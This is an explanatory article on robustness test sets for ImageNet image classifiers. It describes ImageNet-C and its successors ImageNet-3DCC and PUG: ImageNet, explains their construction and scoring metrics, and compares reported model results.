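# Rendered and Diffusion-Generated Successors to ImageNet's Robustness Test Sets

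## How ImageNet robustness is tested and why new test sets were made

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list. For more than a decade, researchers have compared classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs arranged by WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. The full collection holds 14,197,087 images in 21,841 classes, according to *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023), but "ImageNet" usually means a smaller version with 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 for evaluation. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the percentage of test images for which the model's most confident answer matches the label. Top-1 error is 100% minus top-1 accuracy.

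Scores on ImageNet rose quickly. AlexNet, the 2012 network that brought deep learning into mainstream computer vision, misclassifies 43.5% of the evaluation images. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became the standard baseline a few years later, misclassifies 23.9%, and in 2015 one team announced a model that made fewer errors than people. But the training and evaluation photographs were collected from the same sources in the same way, so a good score mostly shows that a model can classify new pictures similar to those it was trained on. It doesn't show whether the model can recognize objects in fog or a chair lying on its side.

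Such a systematic difference between training images and test images is a distribution shift. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a change in P(X), the distribution of images, while P(Y|X), the label that belongs to a given image, stays the same. For example, a bus in fog should still be labeled a bus. The second condition is easy to take for granted with photographs but much harder to guarantee with computer-made pictures. If the software fails to draw the bus, a classifier that answers "road" has made no mistake. Researchers call images out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from the training data in a stated respect, so the term only has meaning relative to a particular training set. A pencil sketch is OOD for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but quite possibly not for one trained on images from the web.

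### The older test sets

Work on ImageNet robustness before 2025 leaned heavily on five test sets from 2019 and 2020.

- ImageNet-C consists of the ordinary evaluation photographs with damage added by algorithm. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 corruptions (transformations, such as blur or fog, that degrade an image and leave its label unchanged), each at five severities.
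- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, gathered them mainly from Flickr, knowing that ImageNet's instructions to annotators had excluded such pictures.
- ImageNet-Sketch, which *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) introduced, holds 50,000 black-and-white sketches from Google Image searches, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes.
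- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unaltered web photographs from 200 classes, all of which ResNet-50 misclassifies. For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded 81,413 photographs, threw out those that ResNet-50 recognised, and after more filtering and a final choice by hand kept 80.
- ObjectNet holds 50,000 photographs of household objects in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid people to photograph objects at home, with the room, the rotation of the object and the camera angle chosen at random.

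All five proved hard for the models of their day. ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs from ImageNet-R's 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. On ImageNet-A, DenseNet-121 reached about 2% accuracy, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%. DenseNet-121 was not used to select the photographs, so its low accuracy suggests that they are hard for models other than ResNet-50, which was. The last four sets are still in use, and *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) evaluates on all of them.

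### Two ways to score robustness

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. For a corruption type c, with E(s, c) the top-1 error at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for the model ÷ [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] for AlexNet

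and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 66 on fog and 77 on JPEG compression. With only those two corruptions its mCE would be (66 + 77) / 2 = 71.5; over all 15 it is 76.7. Note that 66 is a ratio and not an error rate. If AlexNet misclassified 70% of the foggy images, ResNet-50 would misclassify about 46%.

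A model's mCE can fall simply because the model has become more accurate on all images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's error on clean images before dividing, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet, so its higher accuracy on corrupted images came from its higher accuracy overall.

Effective robustness is an attempt to remove this confusion. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted accuracy on a shifted test set against accuracy on ImageNet for 78 standard models. On most of the shifts they tried, the points fall close to a straight line once both axes use a logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)). The line gives a baseline β: the shifted accuracy to expect from a given ImageNet accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is then

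ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted set. Take two models from their discussion. One falls from 0.80 to 0.75 under the shift and the other from 0.90 to 0.76. The second has the higher shifted accuracy. Suppose, though, that the baseline predicts 0.70 for the first and 0.82 for the second. Their effective robustness is then +0.05 and −0.06, and the first model is the robust one.

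A model with a good ρ can still perform poorly. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small worst-case changes to its input, and the gap between its errors on photographs and on renditions shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points. But its error on the renditions rose from 63.9% to 68.6%, because the training made the model less accurate overall. A single fitted line can also fail to describe the results. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance while stronger ones improve steeply. This kink comes from using ResNet-50 to pick the images, and the same distortion can affect any test set built from images that a known model gets wrong.

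By 2020, researchers already disagreed about whether results on artificial images predict results on real ones. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models in 213 conditions and found that robustness to edited images was at best weakly predictive of robustness to unedited ones. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. One model trained on 300 million images did slightly worse under shift than its standard accuracy predicted. Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed. They trained a ResNet-50 on artificially distorted pictures and cut its error on ImageNet-R, whose images nobody had altered for the test, from 63.9% to 53.2%. However, the same kind of training did little to improve accuracy on shopfronts photographed in a different country. The two results are easier to reconcile than the papers suggest, because robustness to artificial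 distortions seems to carry over when the real shift concerns texture and local detail. For other real shifts, and for rendered and generated test sets, that link needs separate evidence.

### CLIP and LAION

The largest gains in effective robustness came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusts both networks so that the embeddings are similar for each true pair and dissimilar for every other pairing of an image and a text in the batch.

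CLIP can classify images without training on the classes in question, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP predicts the class whose sentence embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million training photographs. Using the "photo of" template instead of bare class names added 1.3 points, and averaging 80 templates added another 3.5, so zero-shot scores from two papers are comparable only if the prompts match.

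CLIP also closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on seven test sets with natural distribution shifts, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training set, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Part of CLIP's advantage therefore seems to come from not specialising in ImageNet. Another part may come from its 400 million training images from the web, which presumably include many cartoons, toys and sketches. Outsiders could not check this because OpenAI released the model but not its training data.

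Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built an open substitute, *LAION-5B*. They collected images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, keeping those with alt-text, the description a page supplies in case an image fails to load. They then used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text matched poorly. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion with English text. CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, an earlier release of 400 million pairs, match or come close to OpenAI's. Models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of scraped images are called web-scale models.

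LAION made it possible to search a web-scale training set for the pictures in a test set. It also supplied the training data for Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Stable Diffusion's training data therefore overlaps with that of LAION-trained classifiers, and it is unclear which way this biases their scores when they are tested on its pictures.

### Diffusion models and Fréchet inception distance

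A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to remove noise from them. In training, a program mixes random noise into a real image, from a trace to enough to hide the picture completely. A network receives the noisy image and the noise level and predicts the noise, and training adjusts the network until its predictions are close. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, subtracts a little of it, and repeats, often a few dozen times, until a clean picture remains.

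Text guides the noise removal. During training, the network also receives an encoding of the image's caption, so its prediction comes to depend on the words, which the user supplies at generation. Most systems compute the prediction both with and without the text and exaggerate the difference, which makes the images match the prompt more closely but also makes them less varied. The same method can edit a photograph by adding some noise and then removing it under a new description, which keeps the rough layout but changes details. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image and then expands the result into pixels. Compressing and expanding an image alters fine detail even when nothing is edited. Traces like this are generator artifacts, and they may affect a classifier separately from the intended change.

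Fréchet inception distance (FID) puts a number on how far apart two collections of images are. As *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) defines it, one passes every image through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and records the activity of a late layer. Each collection then reduces to the mean m and covariance matrix C of those features, and the distance between the two matching Gaussian distributions is

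FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares average features and the second how the features vary together. Hendrycks and colleagues measured 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets and 50.40 between the validation set and ImageNet-A. FID responds to differences of every kind, though. A generated test set might lie far from ImageNet because its objects stand in odd places or because the generator left artifacts, and the one number cannot separate the two.

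### Why researchers built successors

Photographing controlled scenes is laborious. For ObjectNet, 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and the team threw out about 48%, often because a worker without the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. Barbu and colleagues estimated 1.5 minutes a photograph and ten dollars an hour, which comes to only about $24,000 in pay, so the main obstacle was probably limited coverage rather than money. The objects had to be common, safe and light enough to move, the backgrounds were limited to four kinds of room, and each new class or condition would need another round of workers. Web searches are cheaper, but they return only what people have posted and cannot hold an object fixed while its background changes.

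Corruptions can be applied to any photograph with exact control and almost no effort, but they are less realistic. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) point out in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* that corruptions like ImageNet-C's ignore the scene's depth. They apply the same motion blur to the whole picture, whereas a moving camera blurs nearby objects more than distant ones, and real fog obscures distant objects more than nearby ones.

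Web-scale models added two problems, saturation and contamination. A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them, which Li and colleagues report for ImageNet-C. Contamination is a risk because the training data may already contain the test images, near-copies of them, or the kind of shift the test is meant to introduce. Li and colleagues also found noise, blur and weather much like ImageNet-C's in LAION-400M. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that anyone could search training sets for copies, but this does not address the many similar pictures on the web.

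The successors make their images in four ways:

- Altering photographs with depth. Software estimates how far away each part of the scene is and adjusts blur or fog to match.
- Rendering 3D models. A graphics program draws a virtual object under a chosen camera, light and background, though Kar and colleagues worry that results from simulators may not generalise to real scenes.
- Editing photographs. A diffusion model changes the background, say, and leaves the original object in place.
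- Generating from text. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, gave Stable Diffusion prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", which frees the test from both the photographer and the web search.

Labels are more reliable for rendered images than for diffusion-generated ones. A renderer draws the object it has loaded, but a diffusion model may not draw the object named in its text prompt, so a person still has to check that the object is in the image.

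## ImageNet-3DCC: corruptions that follow the depth of the scene

Kar and colleagues pair each photograph with a depth map, which records the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel, so that blur and fog can vary with distance. Their collection, 3D Common Corruptions (3DCC), has 20 corruptions. In May 2022 they released ImageNet-3DCC, which applies 12 of these at five severities to ImageNet's 50,000 evaluation photographs, for a total of three million test images.

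The labels are about as reliable as ImageNet-C's, at least until the fog or blur hides the object completely. The underlying photographs are also the same, so a web-scale model may have been trained on the originals. ImageNet-3DCC differs in the realism of its corruptions, and whether this changes what the test measures is an open question.

### Blur from a lens and from a moving camera

A camera lens brings one distance into focus, and objects look blurrier the farther they are from that distance. ImageNet-C's defocus blur ignores this and softens the whole picture equally. The 3DCC version works in four steps:

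1. The program divides the range of depths into intervals and cuts the photograph into layers, one for each interval.
2. It chooses a near or a far region to keep sharp.
3. It computes how much to blur every other layer from its distance to the sharp region, using a simple geometric model of a camera.
4. It blurs the layers and stacks them again, with partly transparent edges so that no hard seams appear.

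Kar and colleagues call the two resulting corruptions near focus and far focus. They are probably very different tests for a classifier, because the labelled object in an ImageNet photograph is often in the foreground. Near focus then tends to leave the object sharp and blur only the background, while far focus blurs the object itself. The extra realism adds little computing time, since a batch of 128 images takes 0.87 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 0.54 seconds for the ordinary defocus blur.

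Motion blur needs more work, because the program has to estimate what the camera would have recorded from positions it never occupied. When a camera moves sideways by a distance b, a point at depth d shifts across the picture by f·b/d, where f is the focal length. An object at depth 1 therefore smears over four times the distance of an object at depth 4. To reproduce this effect, the program

1. places every pixel in three-dimensional space at its recorded depth, which gives a cloud of coloured points;
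2. defines a short path for a virtual camera;
3. draws the cloud as it would look from successive positions along the path;
4. fills the gaps that open up where the moving camera looks behind an object, using an inpainting network (one that invents plausible content for missing areas);
5. combines the views into one picture, much as a camera sensor averages the light that arrives while the shutter is open.

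Moving the camera parallel to the image produces XY motion blur, while moving it towards or away from the scene produces Z motion blur. Step 4 adds some invented content even in this method, but only in small gaps, and the averaging then smooths it.

The lighting corruptions require a mesh, a full model of the scene's surfaces. Kar and colleagues load it into Blender, a 3D graphics program, and add a light at the camera's position (flash), a light outside the camera's view (shadow) or several lights at once. For the video corruptions, they make a short clip from one photograph by moving the virtual camera, as they do for motion blur. They then compress the clip heavily with H.265, a common video format, or imitate transmission errors, and keep a single frame.

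### A worked example with fog

For fog, Kar and colleagues use the standard optical model:

I(x) = R(x)·t(x) + A·(1 − t(x)), with t(x) = exp(−β·d(x))

Here R(x) is the brightness of pixel x in the clear photograph, I(x) is its brightness in the foggy one, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t(x) is the share of the surface's light that reaches the camera. It shrinks as the depth d(x) grows, and it shrinks faster when β, the thickness of the fog, is larger.

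For example, a dark surface might have R = 0.2 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), in fog with A = 0.9 and β = 0.5. At depth 1, t = exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, and the pixel becomes 0.2 × 0.61 + 0.9 × 0.39 ≈ 0.48. At depth 4, t = exp(−2) ≈ 0.14, and the pixel becomes about 0.81, close to the colour of the fog. Fog applied without regard to depth would brighten both pixels equally.

The loss of contrast probably affects a classifier more than the brightening does. Suppose two patches at the same depth have brightnesses of 0.2 and 0.6 without fog. The fog term A·(1 − t) is the same for both, so the difference between them falls from 0.4 to 0.4 × t, which is 0.24 at depth 1 and about 0.05 at depth 4. An animal close to the camera keeps most of its markings, while the trees behind it fade to a nearly uniform grey.

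### ImageNet has no depth data

ImageNet's photographs come without depth maps, so Kar and colleagues estimated them with MiDaS, a network that predicts relative depth from a single image. MiDaS can indicate that a tree is behind a dog, and roughly how their distances compare, but not how many metres away either is. It predicts the inverse of depth, 1/d, up to an unknown scale and an unknown offset, and the two unknowns cause different kinds of error.

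When the scale of the depths is unknown, the overall strength of the effect is arbitrary. In the fog equation, doubling every depth has the same effect as doubling β. The fog still thickens with distance within an image, but a close-up of a beetle can receive about as much fog as a view of a mountain. Real fog would be invisible over the few centimetres between the lens and the beetle. Motion blur has the same problem, since scaling all the depths has the same effect as changing how far the camera moved.

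An unknown offset also distorts the ratios between depths in a picture. Suppose two surfaces are at depths 1 and 4, so their inverse depths are 1 and 0.25. If both predictions are 0.25 too high, the inverse depths become 1.25 and 0.5, which correspond to depths of 0.8 and 2. Even after rescaling to put the near surface back at depth 1, the far one is at 2.5 instead of 4. With the values from the fog example, the far surface's brightness would be about 0.70 instead of 0.81.

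MiDaS also makes ordinary prediction errors. If it misplaces the outline of an object, a rim of sharp background can surround a blurred dog, or part of the dog can end up in the wrong layer. Kar and colleagues accept that the quality of the 3D data limits the realism of 3DCC, and they expect it to improve with better depth predictors. These errors make the corruptions less realistic, though they don't make any label wrong. Realism is the main argument for using ImageNet-3DCC instead of ImageNet-C.

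### Which corruptions the ImageNet version contains

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the 12 corruptions in ImageNet-3DCC in its evaluation code. Judging by Kar and colleagues' descriptions, the corruptions vary widely in how much they use depth.

| Corruption | Effect on the picture | Role of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Near focus, far focus | One range of depths stays sharp | Sets the blur of each layer |
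| XY motion blur, Z motion blur | Streaks from a moving camera | Sets how far each point moves |
| Fog 3D | Haze that thickens with distance | Sets the thickness at each pixel |
| Flash | Light from the camera's position | Sets how the light falls on surfaces |
| H.265 ABR, H.265 CRF, bit error | Damage from video compression or transmission | Only creates the movement in the clip |
| ISO noise, low light, colour quantisation | Grain, darkness, fewer distinct colours | None |

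So depth determines how the damage varies across the image in only six of the 12 corruptions. The three video corruptions use depth only to create plausible movement for H.265 to compress, and the last three don't use it at all. Flash may not belong in the first group, because the method Kar and colleagues describe requires a mesh, which ImageNet lacks. Their main paper doesn't explain how they produced flash for ImageNet.

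ImageNet-3DCC lacks eight of the original 20 corruptions: shadow, multiple lights, changes in field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, small jitters in viewpoint, changes in an object's apparent size, and occlusion by other objects. Most of these need a complete 3D model of the scene. They are arguably the largest loss, since they change the view of an object and not just the quality of the picture. In the original paper, Kar and colleagues tested occlusion on two models that outline the objects in a scene. The better model outlined a fridge equally well until about half of it was hidden, while its results for a couch declined steadily as more of the couch was hidden. Researchers who want such tests for ImageNet classes have to render 3D models.

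### Matching the severities to ImageNet-C

Severity 3 means little unless it represents a comparable amount of damage in both test sets. Kar and colleagues matched the two with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares an altered picture with its original in small windows. For windows x and y,

SSIM(x, y) = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] ÷ [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where μ is the average brightness, σ² the variance, σₓᵧ the covariance, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score is 1 for identical windows and lower the more they differ. For a corruption with a counterpart in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur, they adjusted each severity until the average SSIM over all images was the same in both. For the others, they chose settings that grow stronger step by step within a similar range. They describe this calibration for their first dataset,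 16,000 test images from Taskonomy, a collection of scanned building interiors.

Two foggy versions of the same picture can have equal average SSIM but differ in difficulty for a classifier. Suppose half the picture's area is at depth 1 and half at depth 4, again with β = 0.5. Ignoring brightness and the small constants, the contrast part of the SSIM is 2t/(1 + t²), which is about 0.89 for the near half and 0.27 for the far half, or 0.58 on average. A uniform fog reaches the same 0.58 with t ≈ 0.32 everywhere. An object in the near half then keeps 61% of its contrast in the depth-aware fog and 32% in the uniform one. The depth-aware version is therefore much easier if the object is near and harder if it is far away.

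### Checks against better renderings

Labelled photographs of the same scene with and without real lens blur are scarce, so Kar and colleagues compared their blur with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual-effects program. They used both methods to make near-focus and far-focus versions of 200 images from Hypersim, a dataset of computer-rendered interiors with exact depth. They then measured the error on each version of a network that predicts surface normals, the direction the surface faces at each pixel. Across images, the errors with their blur and with the After Effects blur had a correlation of 0.80.

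Some images are hard for the network however they are corrupted, and this alone would produce a positive correlation. Kar and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two corruptions from ImageNet-C. Defocus blur, the closest equivalent, and shot noise, an unrelated control, both agreed less well with After Effects. This is fairly good evidence that varying the blur with depth captures something that uniform blur misses. But the test covered only the focus corruptions, used exact depth, and compared them with the output of another computer program.

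A separate check of predicted depth used Replica, a set of scanned indoor spaces with known depth, to generate 1,280 corrupted images for three corruptions, once from the true depth and once from MiDaS predictions. The surface-normal network's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. This measures agreement between the network's errors, not between the depth maps, and it would stay the same if predicted depth made every image easier by the same amount. Replica's rooms are also a narrow sample compared with ImageNet, which has many animals, close-ups and outdoor scenes.

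Neither check used a classifier. A surface-normal network makes a prediction at every pixel, so blur on a background wall affects its score as much as blur on a chair in front, whereas a classifier may hardly need the wall. The correlations support the realism of the images, but they are weak evidence that a classifier's ranking or error rate on ImageNet-3DCC would match its results under real blur.

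### Whether the 3D corruptions test anything new

To measure overlap with ImageNet-C's corruptions, Kar and colleagues correlated the surface-normal network's errors for pairs of corruptions. The mean correlation was 0.32 for pairs within ImageNet-C, 0.28 for pairs within their own set, and 0.30 for pairs with one corruption from each. They concluded that the two sets do not overlap much, which seems right, though the differences are small. A 3D corruption is about as distinct from a typical ImageNet-C corruption as ImageNet-C's corruptions are from one another.

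Their training experiments are more persuasive. When they trained a surface-normal model further on ImageNet-C's corruptions, its error on those corruptions fell by about 10%, from 6.43 to 5.78 (on a scale multiplied by 100), but its error on the 3D corruptions fell by only 3%, from 6.13 to 5.94. The benefit should have carried over better if the 3D corruptions were minor variants of the old ones. When they added depth-aware blur and lighting to the training, the error fell to 5.42 on the 3D corruptions and 5.32 on ImageNet-C's, and it fell from 6.50 to 4.94 on the After Effects images.

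The depth-aware training did not help on ordinary photographs. On OASIS, a collection of varied real pictures with human annotations, the model's angular error rose from 23.67 to 24.65. Kar and colleagues caution that OASIS scores can vary a lot, so the increase may be noise.

### Results for ImageNet classifiers

In *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition* (2022), Kar, Yeo and Zamir present ImageNet-3DCC as a hard test that exposes weaknesses ImageNet-C misses. Their evidence comes from comparing the mean corruption errors (mCE) of models that others had trained to be robust:

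- ANT, which trains a classifier on noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible, has a better mCE than AugMix on ImageNet-C. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of each training image. On ImageNet-3DCC the two perform about equally.
- DeepAugment, which passes training images through a network with randomly disturbed weights, improves mCE when combined with AugMix. The improvement is much larger on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-3DCC.

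Kar and colleagues also report similar general trends on both test sets, which they expected because 2D and 3D corruptions are not completely separate. The differences suggest that some methods are better suited to ImageNet-C than to corruptions in general. They are harder to attribute to geometry, because video damage accounts for a quarter of ImageNet-3DCC's corruptions and has no direct equivalent in ImageNet-C, where the closest corruption is JPEG compression. Kar and colleagues also did not balance the corruption types, so a method can do better or worse relative to others simply because the mix changed. Comparing matching pairs, such as 3D fog with ordinary fog at equal severity, would isolate the effect of depth far better than comparing two averages.

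Newer results point the same way. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, tested models on both sets before and after applying a method of their own. Early in training, it keeps the filters in the network's first stage that respond most stably to corrupted images, and replaces the rest with flipped and shuffled copies of those. A selection of their mCE scores (lower is better):

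| Model or training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3DCC | ImageNet-C, with their method | ImageNet-3DCC, with their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 86.2 | 82.8 | 84.9 | 82.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 73.2 | 72.4 | 71.3 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 70.3 | 68.1 | 68.3 |
| Mixup | 71.7 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 66.5 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 60.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 53.6 | 53.1 | 50.7 | 51.8 |

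Each score is relative to AlexNet's errors on the same test set, so the two columns have different baselines. The lower numbers for ImageNet-3DCC therefore don't mean that it is the easier test.

Yang and colleagues list 11 models that don't use their method, and these rank in the same order on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC, apart from a tie on ImageNet-C that ImageNet-3DCC breaks. ImageNet-3DCC therefore adds very little for choosing among ordinary models. The rankings may agree partly because the models are so different. They range from a small network for phones to a large modern one, and almost any reasonable test would put those two in the same order.

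ImageNet-3DCC is more useful for checking methods that aim at robustness. Yang and colleagues' method improves all 11 models on both test sets, but it improves every model less on ImageNet-3DCC. The average gain is about 3.7 points on ImageNet-C and 1.7 on ImageNet-3DCC. The DeepAugment result from 2022 was similar. Croce and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC to RobustBench because they thought existing models may have overfitted to ImageNet-C, and the smaller gains fit that concern. But modern training lowers ResNet-50's mCE slightly more on ImageNet-3DCC (10.9 points) than on ImageNet-C (10.2 points).

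An average score can hide large differences between models on individual corruptions. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small vision transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-S, while reducing the number of image patches they process to save computation. At the highest severity, DeiT-S classifies 59.8% of images correctly under colour quantisation, compared with 41.6% for ViT-S. Under H.265 compression at a limited bit rate, ViT-S leads by 45.9% to 43.1%. Colour quantisation, which produces the 18-point gap, doesn't use depth, so a model can do well on a "3D" benchmark for reasons unrelated to 3D.

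Much of the recent work with ImageNet-3DCC concerns test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting to the test images as they arrive. *Maintain Plasticity in Long-timescale Continual Test-time Adaptation* (2024) and *IMSE* (2026) both use the dataset this way. *IMSE* describes it as more challenging than 2D corruptions because scene geometry makes its shifts more realistic. However, greater realism can also make a corruption easier. In the fog example, leaving a nearby object clear is more realistic and makes the object easier to recognise.

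Scores from different papers also may not be comparable. RobustBench's sample code uses 5,000 photographs for each corruption and severity, a tenth of the full set, and reports plain accuracy instead of mCE. *Later Is Better* uses the same 5,000 photographs and only the highest severity, so its percentages are not directly comparable with Yang and colleagues' scores.

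## PUG: ImageNet and other test sets rendered from 3D models

Fully rendered test sets use no photographs, so researchers can turn an object around or move it to another scene, which they cannot do with ImageNet-3DCC. *PUG* (Bordes et al., 2023), short for Photorealistic Unreal Graphics, presents four datasets that a team at Meta rendered with Unreal Engine, a program for making video games and film effects. PUG: ImageNet is the one for testing ImageNet classifiers.

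### How PUG: ImageNet is made

PUG: ImageNet uses 724 ready-made 3D models, or assets, from the website Sketchfab. The team picked them by hand to match 151 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, with about five objects per class. Most are manufactured things such as toasters, jeeps and sewing machines, but some are food and a few are animals. Each image shows one object and takes about a second to render on one graphics card, so the full set of 88,328 images takes roughly 25 hours.

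Only one property changes at a time, while the others keep their default values. The default background is a salt flat, the plainest of the 64 scenes. Each object appears in 122 images:

| Factor | Images per object | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 64 | The scene, such as a museum, a beach or a subway |
| Object pose | 18 | Six angles each of yaw (turning on the spot), pitch (tipping forwards or back) and roll (tipping sideways) |
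| Camera | 18 | The same three rotations, applied to the camera |
| Texture | 9 | The object's own surface, a plain colour, or a pattern such as grass or sky |
| Light | 7 | White light or one of six colours |
| Size | 6 | From 0.5 to 1.6 times the default |

A file records the settings of every image. Accuracy on a factor is the share of correct answers among the images in which that factor varied. If a model recognises a toaster on the salt flat but not in the museum, the change of scene caused the error.

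The factors aren't perfectly separated. The scenes include a Tokyo street at night and an ocean floor, so changing the background presumably also changes the lighting.

### Accuracy by factor

A selection of the top-1 accuracies that Bordes and colleagues report, in per cent:

| Model | ImageNet | Object yaw | Object roll | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, modern training | 81.5 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
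| Swin-B | 83.6 | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| ViT-B | 84.3 | 38.0 | 20.5 | 33.0 | 28.5 | 26.6 | 4.1 |
| ViT-L | 85.8 | 52.4 | 28.4 | 46.4 | 42.9 | 34.6 | 8.9 |
| DINOv2-B | 84.5 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 400 million images | 72.8 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 2 billion images | 75.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 46.8 | 39.4 | 30.8 | 4.8 |

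Swin-B and ViT-B are both vision transformers, but Swin-B compares image patches within small windows, while ViT-B compares every patch with every other. ViT-B is more accurate on ImageNet by less than a point. On PUG: ImageNet, Swin-B does better on every factor, leading by 19 points when the object turns, 20 when its size changes and 15 when the background changes.

Bordes and colleagues also correlated ImageNet accuracy with accuracy on each factor. The correlations ranged from −0.10 for texture to 0.61 for camera roll, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the accuracies are unrelated, because the reported p-values are consistent with a sample of only nine models, and with nine models a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant. The contrast between Swin-B and ViT-B is more convincing.

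The CLIP models, which classified the images zero-shot, do better on PUG: ImageNet than their ImageNet accuracy would suggest. The version trained on 400 million images is 13 points behind ViT-L on ImageNet but nearly level with it on yaw and ahead on size. The same architecture trained on two billion LAION images scores 2.5 points higher on ImageNet than the 400-million-image version, but lower on nine of the ten PUG measurements (three rotations each for object and camera, plus the other four factors).

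The very low scores for lighting may be due to the scene rather than the coloured light, because Bordes and colleagues varied the light in a scene called Opera instead of on the salt flat.

### Separating the factor from the rendered look

ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 81.5% on photographs to 38.0% on rendered objects that are only rotated in place. Some of that drop may come from the rotation and some from the look of game graphics, which ResNet-50 never saw in training.

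To find out which, Bordes and colleagues looked at ResNet-101's accuracy class by class. The model got at least one image right in all but three classes: submarine, shirt and loupe. They assume that if a model recognises a class once, its failures on other images of that class are probably due to the changed factors.

One success is an easy requirement to meet, though. ResNet-101's accuracy on locomotives was 0.31%, which matches one correct answer in 320 images (five objects in front of 64 backgrounds). Random guessing among 1,000 classes would get at least one of 320 right about 27% of the time. The check is reasonable for soccer balls and pineapples, where accuracy was 100% and 96%. For the many classes below 10%, the rendered look or a poor 3D model remains a good explanation for the low accuracy.

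PUG: Animals, another dataset in the same paper, provides a better control. It shows 70 animals in every combination of 64 backgrounds, three sizes, four textures and four camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on the renders with 50 of the backgrounds and tested it on the same animals against the other 14. It scored more than 99% on its training images and 80% on the new backgrounds. The same engine produced the training and test images, so the rendered look cannot explain the drop. Some of the drop may be the ordinary difference in accuracy between training images and new ones, but accuracy fell much further when the network trained on only 30 backgrounds. This is good evidence that backgrounds matter to a network trained on renders, but it doesn't show how much of an ImageNet classifier's drop in accuracy on PUG: ImageNet comes from the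 background.

### A thesis with an unaltered render as control

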